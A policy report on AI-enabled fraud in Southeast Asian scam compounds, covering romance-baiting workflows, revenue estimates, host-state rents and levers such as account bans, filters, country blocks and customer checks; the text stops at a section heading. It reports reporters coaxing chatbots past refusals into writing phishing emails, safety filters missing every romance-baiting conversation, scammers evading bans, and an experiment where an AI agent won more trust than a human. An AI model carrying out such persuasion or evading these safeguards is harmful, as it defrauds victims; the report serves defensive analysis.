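# Controlling AI-Enabled Fraud Sheltered by the States That Host It

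## How sheltered fraud industries work, and four ways to act against them

Much of the world's online fraud now comes from scam compounds. These are guarded sites, often converted casinos or apartment blocks, where hundreds or thousands of people work for one or more criminal companies, cheating strangers abroad through chat apps and fake investment websites. Traffickers brought many of these workers in with false job offers. The compounds are most concentrated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. UN Geneva (2026), summarising a study by the UN human rights office, estimates that at least 300,000 people are in such operations across Southeast Asia. Many of them now use AI tools to translate, write messages and change faces on video calls.

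Many walled fraud sites have stayed open for years, although a site with several thousand residents is easy to find. Often the landlord or protector holds office or commands the local militia in the host jurisdiction, the state or armed-group territory where the fraudsters work. The victims' governments have no police there, so they can act only from outside, by targeting what the industry buys, its money, or the rulers who shelter it.

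### One scam, from first message to laundered money

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds a false friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest account of how the work runs. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them trafficking survivors and some managers, smugglers and money launderers. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews.

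The fraud begins with a text to a "wrong number" or a message on a dating site. The worker sends it from an account registered with someone else's identity documents, which cost the company $70 to $100. The worker also plays a character. One survivor from Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty business, a trade the company chose because most men would not ask about the details. Within a few conversations the worker has to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily schedule and experience of investing. The team then decides whether to spend more time on the person. If so, the worker suggests moving to an encrypted app, out of sight of the dating site's moderators.

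Workers then message the target daily for weeks or months. They paste from scripts and train in giving the target "emotional value", and some use chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the target insists on a video call, the company uses deepfake software or a hired model. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a Telegram advertisement from October 2026 that offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work nights in Pakistan. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has read thousands of such advertisements, says it has the typical signs of recruitment for romance-scam calls.

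Once the target trusts the character, a senior operator takes over. The target opens an account on an investment site that exists only to show false profits. A person held in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told the researchers that a copy of such a site, including its source code, costs a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Early on, the target can often withdraw a small gain in real money. The target then deposits larger sums, but when they try to withdraw, the operators demand an invented fee, freeze the account or claim a "system error". Losses often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

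The money usually arrives as cryptocurrency, often as a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. Launderers pass it through many wallets, pool it and cash it out through brokers or shell companies. A fraud company that doesn't know how to do this can hire a launderer on a guarantee marketplace. These online markets, often on Telegram, hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. The best known belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate.

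The compound's management sells the rest as a package: offices, beds, food, internet access (police have found Starlink satellite terminals at raided Cambodian sites) and, according to Gressel and colleagues, protection from the local authorities. Labour is the main input. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust. Recruiters fill these jobs through fraudulent advertisements, and managers then hold people by confiscating their passports, beating them and inventing debts. One insider's bill included a charge for "breathing seaside air". NDTV, citing the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that workers come from at least 80 countries and territories and that recruiters now ask for German, Polish and Dutch speakers.

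A single fraud depends on a dozen purchases. The company running it could quickly replace some of the sellers. Outside pressure is most likely to work where the company depends on a chokepoint, a service that many criminals need and few firms provide.

### How big the industry is

Nobody outside the companies has seen their books, so analysts estimate their income by multiplying the number of workers by the amount each is assumed to bring in. *Policies and Patterns* (Sims, 2025), a study of Cambodia, explains the calculation behind the figures that officials quote most. UNODC and the United States Institute of Peace, a research body that Congress funded, took an estimate of 100,000 workers and assumed that each brings in $350 a day, which gives about $12.5 billion a year. Sims used a newer count of 150,000 workers with the same $350 and got $19 billion.

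Sims calls such figures "undoubtedly rough". The daily $350 is an industry rule of thumb, and the estimates assume that every worker earns it on nearly every day of the year. If the true average were $175, the industry would be half the size. The comparison with national income is weaker still. Sims calculates that the higher figure is 60% of Cambodia's 2022 GDP of $32 billion. On the same base the lower figure would be 39%, but *How online scam centres have enabled crime syndicates to infiltrate Cambodia*, in Melbourne Asia Review, puts it at about a quarter of GDP. GDP also counts only value added inside the country, while much of the scam revenue belongs to foreign syndicates and leaves. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to what Cambodia would lose if the compounds closed.

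For the wider region, UN Geneva estimates $43.8 billion a year for the Mekong countries and about $64 billion worldwide, but notes that exact profits are hard to calculate. *The Accountability Gap* (Pytlak, Weatherby and Scoggin, 2026) attributes the same $64 billion to syndicates in Southeast Asia alone, which shows that sources use these figures inconsistently.

UNODC estimates that victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. Its estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but that covered only East and Southeast Asia, so part of the increase comes from adding two rich countries. Neither range includes Americans, who lost more than $10 billion in 2024 by the US Treasury's estimate. Loss figures are based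 on where victims live, and revenue figures on where fraudsters operate, so one cannot be used to check the other. The industry is certainly very large, but claims that it grew by an exact percentage deserve little trust.

### Who earns from it: three kinds of host

Rents here are the protection fees, leases, bribes and business income that officials, elites or armed groups draw from the fraud industry. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give them. Loughlin (2026), in *Digital Crime, Dirty Money and the State*, argues that in Southeast Asia the industry grew inside existing systems of power, which shared out its income as they had shared out earlier spoils. The older view is that organised crime grows where the state is weak, and that the remedy is better training and better laws. If Loughlin is right, more police training will change little, because the police already know how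 to raid a building. He draws on journalism, NGO reports and other scholars' research, and warns that all revenue figures are approximate.

Cambodia is his clearest case of a state whose elite profits. The same party has ruled since 1979, and its inner circle made its money from timber in the 1990s, then land, then casinos. When the government banned online gambling in 2019 and the pandemic stopped tourism, operators began using casino buildings, payment systems and customer data for fraud. Tycoons close to the party owned much of the property, and local officials protected the sites. Foreign bosses bought citizenship, which protects them from extradition, and some acquired the honorific *oknha*, which requires a gift to the state of at least $500,000. Chen Zhi advised the country's leaders, and the United States later accused his Prince Group of running scam compounds. The Australian Institute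 of International Affairs' *When Fraud Becomes Frontline* names two sitting senators, Ly Yong Phat and Kok An, whom the United States has sanctioned over alleged links to forced-labour scam operations.

Sims goes further than Loughlin, describing officials as partners in the crime and the industry as something the ruling party may need for its own survival. In all 51 of his interviews, people named corruption as a driver. That unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose scholars, journalists, activists, foreign observers and survivors, and spoke to no Cambodian official. He had planned to, but the authorities arrested the local researcher who was to conduct those interviews. The ownership records Sims cites are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on whom he interviewed.

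There is no single ruler to press along Myanmar's border with Thailand, where armed groups tax and police their own territory. The best-documented is the Karen National Army, a militia that has fought beside Myanmar's military and hosts the compound town of Shwe Kokko with a Chinese-run company, Yatai. According to reporting that Loughlin cites, the militia keeps about 30% of profits and Yatai takes 70%. The militia's share is an estimated $192 million a year, which implies total profits of about $640 million. It passes between 10% and 50% of its share to the military, a range too wide to show whether the generals are minor or major beneficiaries. The income has also made the militia harder to command. In 2020–21 the central authorities pressed its leaders to resign over Shwe Kokko. The leaders agreed, but then negotiated and stayed in their posts.

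Laos falls somewhere between these two. Its single ruling party has handed a whole economic zone to a US-sanctioned Chinese casino operator.

Russia is the standard example of a state that tolerates crime aimed abroad. The crime is mainly ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of the gangs behind it have worked from Russia for years, and the constitution forbids extraditing citizens. The state seems to tolerate the gangs on the unwritten condition that they leave Russian victims alone, and some of their programs shut down on computers set to Russian. The gangs need no compounds or trafficked labour, so there is no landlord to name or building to photograph, and what officials get in return is much harder to trace than a lease.

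### The host's choice as an inequality

A simple way to think about all three is to ask when suppression pays for the rulers themselves. They will suppress the industry when

p × L > R + K

where p is the chance that a penalty lands, L is the loss it would cause the rulers personally, R is their rents, and K is the cost to them of a crackdown, including the anger of allies who lose income.

This example uses invented numbers for one year. The rulers receive $400 million in rents, a crackdown would cost them $200 million, and the threatened penalty would cost them $2 billion but has only a 20% chance of being imposed. The expected penalty is $400 million, less than the $600 million they would lose by cracking down, so they leave the compounds alone. If the chance rises to 35%, the expected penalty is $700 million and they act. They also act if the chance stays at 20% but a block on payments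 cuts the rents to $150 million, because they would then lose only $350 million by cracking down. Now suppose the $2 billion penalty falls mostly on garment workers and shopkeepers, and the rulers bear only $200 million of it. Even at a 35% chance, the rulers' expected penalty is $70 million, so they don't act.

Since late 2025, Cambodia has looked like a host near the tipping point. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) counts 146 US sanctions in the campaign to make Cambodia act, but Loughlin thinks pressure from China mattered more. The industry had also begun to hurt tourism, manufacturing and investor confidence, which makes its rents worth less to anyone who owns other businesses. Loughlin concludes that the drawbacks of accommodating the industry had begun to offset the benefits. The government says that by June 2026 it had located more than 500 scam operations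 and closed more than 400, but Amnesty International found that month that the crackdown had left the vast majority of sites standing. In August the government declared that no compounds remained. Chen Zhi was extradited to China in January, but according to Melbourne Asia Review, none of the Cambodian elites named by investigators has faced any consequence.

That pattern suggests an option the inequality leaves out. Rulers can give up foreign partners and empty some buildings, losing little themselves, and hope that this lowers p. Cambodia did something similar in 2022, when operators received warnings before the raids. Nobody can measure R or K from outside, so it is also easy to make the formula fit any outcome after the event. The formula assumes the rulers act as one person, which is roughly fair for Phnom Penh and plainly wrong for the Myanmar border. It is useful for showing which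 term a given pressure is supposed to change.

### Four levers and how to judge them

The outside pressures fall into four groups:

- Access to AI models. A company that runs a hosted model, one that stays on the developer's own servers, can watch for abuse and ban accounts. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.
- Compute and API customers. Makers of scam software rent computing power and reach hosted models through an API, the connection that lets one program send requests to another. Customer checks, or KYC ("know your customer"), would oblige providers to find out who is buying.
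- The money. Banks and stablecoin issuers can stop or freeze payments, and governments can put people and firms on sanctions lists or cut a foreign institution off from US banks.
- Listing the state. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a grey list and a black list of countries, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

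The two AI levers make fraud more expensive to run, which might shrink R indirectly, but they don't target the rulers themselves. Blocking money shrinks R directly, and also raises L when the frozen assets belong to the rulers. A FATF listing acts on L, but may have the same problem as the invented example, where most of the loss fell on people other than the rulers.

For each measure, it helps to ask who must act, whether fraudsters can find substitutes, and whom else it might harm. A single company can impose some bans within days, while other measures need dozens of governments to act. A fake trading site that sells for $200 is hardly worth blocking, because other sellers offer similar ones. A measure may also harm people who did nothing wrong, including trafficked workers, whom authorities have tended to treat as suspects when a compound closes, as Pytlak and colleagues note.

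Finally, displacement is the move of a crime to another place, service or method after enforcement. Pytlak and colleagues report an estimated 200 compound closures by early 2026 and new sites in East Africa, Sri Lanka and Timor-Leste. AI could also let fraud move to a new method, because, as Gressel and colleagues point out, chatbots don't need dormitories that police can raid. Such a fraud would also need less from its host and pay it less. But a new site does not prove that anyone moved there. Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* traces Chinese-speaking syndicates in 45 countries since 2010, so a compound that police discover in Africa after a raid in Cambodia may have existed before the raid.

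## ChatGPT in the compounds and OpenAI's account bans

A company that runs a hosted model can close a fraudster's account in minutes, without help from the officials or militia who shelter him. How much the closure hurts the fraud company depends on what it used the model for and what it can use instead.

### What the workers use it for

In late 2024 Gressel and colleagues began asking the insiders they interviewed about AI. All 34 people they spoke to from then on said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Thirty said they reached it through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Managers strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government would be watching. That fear has some basis, since Beijing has executed 11 people linked to scam centres in Myanmar, according to The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*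 (2026).

Workers routinely ask the model to rewrite rough drafts in a certain style, such as "upper-class professional", to translate into languages they don't speak, including Arabic, Portuguese and Italian, and to draft replies to a target's messages. More ambitious uses, such as writing many versions of the opening "wrong number" text or letting one worker run several chats at once, came up in fewer than 35% of the interviews. No interviewee described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself.

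The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so 34 out of 34 does not measure the whole industry. But other evidence is consistent with their finding. For an investigation that Carrier Management republished in 2025, Reuters interviewed three former forced labourers who had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer their victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan held for about four months in a compound on the Myanmar–Thai border, called ChatGPT the AI tool that scammers use most.

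OpenAI's reports describe the same uses of ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a network that used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and six other languages, including Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Myanmar scam centre where staff used it to organise schedules, allocate desks and dormitory places and manage the accounts. Some of them also asked it about the criminal penalties for online fraud. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers used ChatGPT to understand each other, and that some users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

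So most of these companies use ChatGPT for translation and office work. Losing it would slow their workers and make some languages harder to work in. It would not stop the fraud, because other translation software exists and the compounds were already large before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### Whether a model could replace the workers

A ban would hurt the compounds much more if the model did the chatting. Chatting occupied 87% of the staff in one Myanmar division, and most of it followed scripts that a chatbot could handle. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle to automating it was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than the API. They said this in 2024 and 2025, when API prices were already falling.

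To find out whether a model could do the job, the researchers ran a seven-day experiment. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text with each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in tactics from scam playbooks. The other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American developer Anthropic, and partly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both followed the same week-long plan for building trust and kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site.

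Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (ten people) installed the app that the model suggested and 18% (four people) installed the one that the human suggested. Participants also trusted the model more, on average across three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time). They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants might also have half noticed and not minded.

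The trust result is stronger than the app result. The gap in installations is only six people, which would be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test on paired answers only if nobody had installed the human's app while turning down the model's. The human also recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity tool. The experiment probably overstates the model's lead over a real fraud team, because it compared the model with beginners, whereas workers in a compound have months of practice and quotas that managers enforce with violence. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas most people ignore "wrong number" texts.

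Other limits could instead make the results understate the risk. Nearly all the participants came from a university community and were probably harder to fool than many victims. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable.

Even an excellent chatbot would leave some jobs to people, including the final stage of a scam, which companies reserve for senior operators. Neal Jetton, who heads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, told The Star in early 2026 that he had not yet seen AI reduce trafficking into Southeast Asia. He expects it to, because a company with fewer workers avoids the trouble of moving people across borders and bribing officials. If he is right, automation will also reduce the rents.

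### Refusals and filters

A developer has four ways to keep fraudsters off a hosted model. It can train the model to refuse, monitor accounts and ban offenders, check who its customers are, or withdraw from a country.

Refusing harmful requests burdens honest users least when it works. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that filters usually check the request, the model's training leads it to decline harmful tasks, and more filters check the answer before the user sees it. Willner called these defences "deeply imperfect", because they reject some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through. In the Reuters tests, six well-known chatbots mostly refused when a reporter made the criminal purpose plain. But the same request could fail in one session and succeed in the next, and reporters eventually got all six to write phishing emails,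 which trick people into giving up personal details. Google retrained its Gemini model after Reuters showed it the results. Companies also face commercial pressure to loosen their rules because, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out, the chatbot with the loosest rules attracts users from its rivals.

Romance-baiting is harder to refuse than phishing because hardly any of its individual messages are harmful. A request to translate a question about someone's day looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a lonely emigrant. Gressel and colleagues invented 250 conversations, each covering a week of friendly contact and trust-building, and ran them through three filters that OpenAI, Google and Meta offer to software developers. Google's and Meta's filters each flagged 2% or less of the conversations, and OpenAI's flagged 18.8%. The researchers read the flagged conversations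 and found that every flag was a mistake, so the true detection rate was zero. One filter, for example, had classed a compliment about the target's awkwardness as harassment.

Meta's filter did far better on cruder frauds, flagging 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of overpayment scams, so it can detect a scam that contains a threat or a demand for money. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. That makes the test hard, but realistic if a human takes over at that point. The researchers propose judging how a whole conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and the talk then turns to investing.

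A refusal also leaves the user free to do the job some other way. One ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

### Monitoring and bans

Investigators who review a whole account have much more evidence than a filter that reads one message. A fraud company that asks for flirtatious replies may also ask for staff rotas and a list of victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls this a "unique vantage point", because the same group may use ChatGPT at several stages of its work, while a dating site or a phone company sees only one. Since then OpenAI has published four more reports with cases from the region, and the main ones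 follow. A task scam offers well-paid online work, then asks the recruit to pay before withdrawing the supposed earnings.

| Published | Scam and likely origin | How it surfaced | Main uses of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance-baiting, Cambodia | OpenAI does not say | Translating chats between Chinese and Japanese or English; replies in the voice of a young woman |
| February 2025 | Task scam, Cambodia | Tip from Meta | Translating between Urdu and English |
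| June 2025 | Task scam ("Wrong Number"), Cambodia | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator | Translating; recruitment texts |
| October 2025 | Fake investment firm, Cambodia | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator | Texts to US phones; staged group chats among invented investors |
| October 2025 | Scam centre, Myanmar | OpenAI does not say | Fraud content; staff administration |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency ("Date Bait"), Cambodia | OpenAI does not say | Adverts; an automated receptionist; daily reports on each target |
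| February 2026 | Fake recovery of earlier scam losses ("False Witness"), Cambodia | OpenAI does not say | Translating; posing as lawyers; forged bar membership cards |
| July 2026 | Romance, investment, gambling and fake police, Cambodia | Lead from WhatsApp | Fake profiles; forged documents; records of workers' debts |

Whenever OpenAI gives some account of how it traced a network, part of the trail lies outside ChatGPT. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, supplied two of the leads, and two networks happened to text an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI doesn't say the texts started those investigations, and its own monitoring may have found the other four. But given how poorly the filters did, many networks may well have come to light only because somebody noticed them elsewhere.

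"Date Bait" gives the most detailed account of a semi-automated fraud. The scam company bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the men on to Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies steered them to a fake dating platform, where they paid for "missions". A "mentor" pressed them for larger sums, and the company invented a final round of fees, which it called the "kill". ChatGPT also wrote daily reports that estimated each victim's kill value. OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts and cut off one API customer. It inferred from the scammers' messages that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it could not check either claim.

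Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the bans achieved, because for these scam cases the company does not publish how many accounts it closed, how long the users stayed away or whether the frauds made less money afterwards. OpenAI says scammers very often respond to a ban by changing their behaviour and trying again. Some Cambodian groups, for instance, told the model to leave out the long dashes that readers have come to associate with AI. In a case unrelated to fraud, a marketing firm in the Philippines that generated political comments tried several times to come back after OpenAI banned it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network the company exposed in July 2026, which worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. It mentions steps to make a return harder but doesn't describe them or say whether they worked.

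Cambodian groups were still using ChatGPT in 2026, the year after the first of these reports. The bans may be so easy to evade that the groups have little reason to switch. Or ChatGPT may be so much better than the alternatives that fraud companies tolerate losing accounts, in which case the bans do hinder them. The interviews fit either explanation, since workers were ordered to use ChatGPT and avoid its Chinese rivals.

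The bans have been most effective when OpenAI shared what it had learned. After it closed the romance-baiting accounts in the first report, it gave its findings to other companies, and Meta traced the activity to what it called a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". In the investment case from October 2025, WhatsApp banned the groups the scammers had been filling with invented investors. The operators then drafted messages blaming a competitor for falsely reporting them, so the ban at least forced them to explain themselves to their targets.

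These leads matter because a lack of AI-written text seldom limits a scam. OpenAI compared the scams and propaganda campaigns in its February 2026 report and found that AI-generated content did not seem to determine which ones reached people. Targeted adverts appear to have been key to the reach of "Date Bait". The companies that carry adverts and messages can therefore disrupt these operations more than the company that supplies the text, if someone tells them where to look.

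Police could use the same material. The Poipet accounts held records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI passed information to the authorities but does not mention any arrest or rescue that followed. Only Cambodian police have the power to enter a building in Poipet, so acting on the lead depends on the host state whose inaction is the problem.

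The published cases are also few compared with the size of the industry. The UN estimates that at least 300,000 people are in such operations, which implies several hundred thousand possible users if the habits of the 34 insiders are at all typical. Two of the networks that OpenAI described in 2026 may each have been dealing with hundreds of targets. The company has taken down other scam operations without describing them in detail, so the real total is higher, but nothing suggests that most workers in the compounds have ever lost an account.

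Other developers have said less about the compounds. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught scammers using Claude for phishing campaigns and had banned them. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that people were using Claude to make their messages more believable and that AI was spreading through every stage of fraud.

### Country blocks

Withdrawing from a whole country is the bluntest restriction and the simplest to announce, but the large American developers have not withdrawn from Cambodia or Laos. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, as does the company's separate list for the OpenAI API. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for its Gemini API and developer site include Cambodia and Laos but not Myanmar. Google directs developers in unlisted places to another of its products, Vertex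 AI, so even there access is not completely blocked.

A country block mainly checks where a connection and a payment come from. OpenAI may suspend an account used from an unsupported country. It also blocks customers who use a payment method from one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

OpenAI supports neither Russia nor China, but its country block failed to keep out some users there, and the company caught them through monitoring instead. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts in Russia that had spread pro-Kremlin content and whose users had hidden behind VPNs. Six months earlier, OpenAI had described a set of accounts, probably run from China, that also connected through VPNs and drafted deceptive emails to Americans.

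A country block would work even less well against the compounds, because most of these companies already use the VPNs they would need to get around it. Thirty of the 34 insiders described VPN use, although OpenAI serves all three countries. Managers may have wanted to hide the compound's location, or they may have brought the habit from China, where users need a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

Ordinary residents mostly have not. Cambodia has about 17 million people, so even by the higher estimate of 150,000 scam workers there are more than a hundred other residents for each one. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription at about $5 a month, in 16 more Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). *Request for More Affordable Pricing for ChatGPT in Myanmar*, a post on OpenAI's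 user forum, describes using the service for education and work and finding the standard $20 a month very hard to afford since the military coup damaged the economy. This is only one user's account, but people in that position would find it harder than a fraud company does to pay for a VPN and a foreign bank card.

They would also lose a defence against scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. The estimate is global, and OpenAI has an interest in a high figure. Even so, recruiters advertise for compound workers in the same region, and a jobseeker who can ask ChatGPT whether an offer in Poipet looks genuine is better off than one who can't.

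A block would put little pressure on the rulers, because it would only slightly raise L, their loss in the inequality p × L > R + K. Senators and militia commanders can easily arrange a connection through Singapore, so nearly all of the harm would fall on students and office workers. In Myanmar, a block would also punish the whole country for compounds on land that the central government does not fully control.

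### Identity checks

Checking customers individually avoids penalizing the honest majority, at least in principle. A developer can ask for a phone number, payment card or identity document, then link accounts that share one, so that banning one account exposes the rest. According to Anthropic's *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations*, the company has required a phone number from a supported country at log-in.

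Fraud companies already deal with such checks on social media platforms. At $70 to $100, a dating profile in someone else's name costs less than a third of the $350 that a worker is assumed to bring in each day. AI accounts may cost more or less, but a company needs at most one per worker, so the price would have to rise many times over before it mattered. Stricter checks would also shut out people without the right papers, including many people in Myanmar displaced by the war.

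Identity checks are more effective against customers who need a lot of access. A company that automates thousands of conversations has to send them through an API, where the volume and payments stand out, while a worker who pastes in one message at a time looks like any other user. Identity checks could therefore become more effective as these companies automate more of their work on hosted models.

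### Open-weight models

A fraud company that keeps losing accounts can switch to an open-weight model, which it can run without an account for the developer to close. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest hosted ones. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so a fraud company can very probably now download a model at least as good as the program that won more trust than the human partners did in the seven-day experiment.

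Translating chats takes much less than that. In its first report from 2025, OpenAI described a tool for monitoring protests in the West, which its makers claimed to have used to supply China's security services. They asked ChatGPT to correct the code, which most often referred to a small version of Meta's Llama that runs on a single good desktop computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. According to its own status reports, the Chinese operation that targeted Japan's prime minister used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, along with locally installed models, especially Chinese ones. The operation is not a fraud company, but its daily work is much the same, with hundreds of people sitting at screens and pretending to be someone else.

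There is less evidence on the fraud companies themselves. Gressel and colleagues found that the syndicates have software teams and AI specialists who build face-swapping and translation tools. These teams could probably install an open-weight model in a few days. At the time of the interviews, most companies had little reason to try, because consumer ChatGPT accounts were good and cheap enough. The order to avoid Chinese models also held them back, though the fear behind it applies mainly to services run from China. A model that runs on the company's own computers need not send anything to its maker. If managers come to trust that, the order will no longer help keep them on ChatGPT.

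A company that switches to running its own models has to buy or rent machines and maintain them, and the smaller models are probably weaker in languages such as Kinyarwanda. Bans can therefore cause some loss of quality and add an expense that is modest for a company already paying for dormitories, guards and protection.

OpenAI and the companies it works with would lose more. Once a group leaves ChatGPT, OpenAI can no longer see its staff rotas, victim lists and debt records, and Meta gets no more leads from that source. More effective bans give groups more reason to leave, so investigators have grounds to watch a network for a while before closing its accounts, although its victims keep losing money in the meantime.

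## Scam software built on commercial models: customer checks and compute controls

Some fraud workers use commercial models such as ChatGPT through a program that gathers all their chat accounts in one window and sends what they type to the model via an API. The model's developer has a contract with the software company and may never learn who is typing. Governments could try to reach these users by requiring developers to check who buys API access, or by controlling the computing power that the models run on.

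### Two software suites

In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of such software for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats. Working with the Associated Press, he learned of the tools from scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then downloaded some of them, read their code and traced the companies behind them.

The 007TG suite had 13 products. The most useful to a scam company was probably SCRM Champion, which put accounts on 15 platforms, including WhatsApp, LINE and Telegram, in one window. It drafted automatic replies and logged each target as a sales lead, so that one worker could pass a target to another, as romance-baiting teams do when a senior operator takes over. Another product, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of employees' desktops and wrote reports on their behaviour. The rest of the suite helped users avoid platforms' defences.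 It provided phone numbers for registering accounts, virtual payment cards and a separate internet address for each account, and one product kept the customer data from banned WhatsApp accounts.

KT Smart Translation had a narrower function. Workers used it to log into their social media accounts and chat in more than 100 languages, and supervisors could translate the logs into Chinese at any time. The software also had a role-play chatbot that retained facts workers gave it about a profession. They could then ask how an engineer or a doctor would answer a target's question.

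Both companies advertised to Chinese businesses that wanted to sell abroad, and an honest exporter could use most of these features. KT's menu languages are harder to explain that way. Besides Chinese and English, they include Amharic, Oromo, Nepali, Sinhala and Mizo, a language of north-east India. A Chinese exporter has little need for Oromo menus, but a compound that holds Ethiopian workers needs them.

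Di Girolamo's evidence about the models behind these programs varies in strength:

| Program | Models and services it can call | Basis for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| SCRM Champion | OpenAI's models, and possibly others through Dify, a platform for switching between models | The vendor's own list of APIs; the program's code is encrypted |
| CloudSeven | More than 20 models and hosting services, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen | Code of the downloaded program |
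| KT Smart Translation | Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Papago for translation; GPT-4 and Gemini chatbots | The vendor's website, and the answers two chatbots gave when asked what they ran on |

A chatbot's own statement of which model it runs on is weak evidence, because chatbots often get this wrong, and "GPT-4" is a common wrong answer. CloudSeven's code is much better evidence, although it shows only which models the program could call, not which ones customers used. The length of its model list is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop fraud by closing accounts, because a user who lost access to OpenAI could switch to another model on the list, and several of them are open-weight.

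### Owners, payment and the shutdown

Yam Weng Cheong, a Malaysian, founded 007TG in 2017. Di Girolamo found no company of that name in registry searches, but website records link it to HiSeven, a Singapore marketing company with a public office and respectable partners. In 2024 HiSeven signed a memorandum with Alibaba Cloud, which also listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its marketplace. KT is far more obscure. Its purported owner is a Singapore company that does not appear in the country's registry, and at least six near-identical websites advertise KT with testimonials from apparently invented customers.

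Both sold mainly through Telegram, where 007TG ran at least 13 channels. To buy its products, customers had to open an account on BitSky, a social network for cryptocurrency users that had the same chief executive as HiSeven. KT accepted payment through Tron, a cryptocurrency network popular with Asian crime groups. This let buyers avoid banks and card companies that might have asked who they were, though the payment method alone proves little because many honest people also use Tron.

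In December 2025, 007TG closed and HiSeven began taking down its sites. 007TG said it closed because hackers had broken into its servers. Di Girolamo does not settle on a cause, but notes that Tudou Guarantee, a guarantee marketplace, stopped almost all its public trading at about the same time, and that police pressure may have played a part.

Chinese police records make the hacking story more believable. In late 2025 the authorities seized the website of a rival product, Haiwang SCRM, and published logs from it. According to Di Girolamo, the logs confirm Haiwang's operators had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the service offline. A competitor may therefore have damaged 007TG more than any regulator. Nothing suggests that an AI developer or a cloud company cut it off.

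Customers had alternatives almost at once. By 12 December the company RoxyBrowser had published a Chinese-language article on choosing a safer alternative to 007TG. Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* describes other Chinese-language adverts offering scam bosses GPT-4 for translation and automatic replies.

### What buyers earned, and three banned accounts

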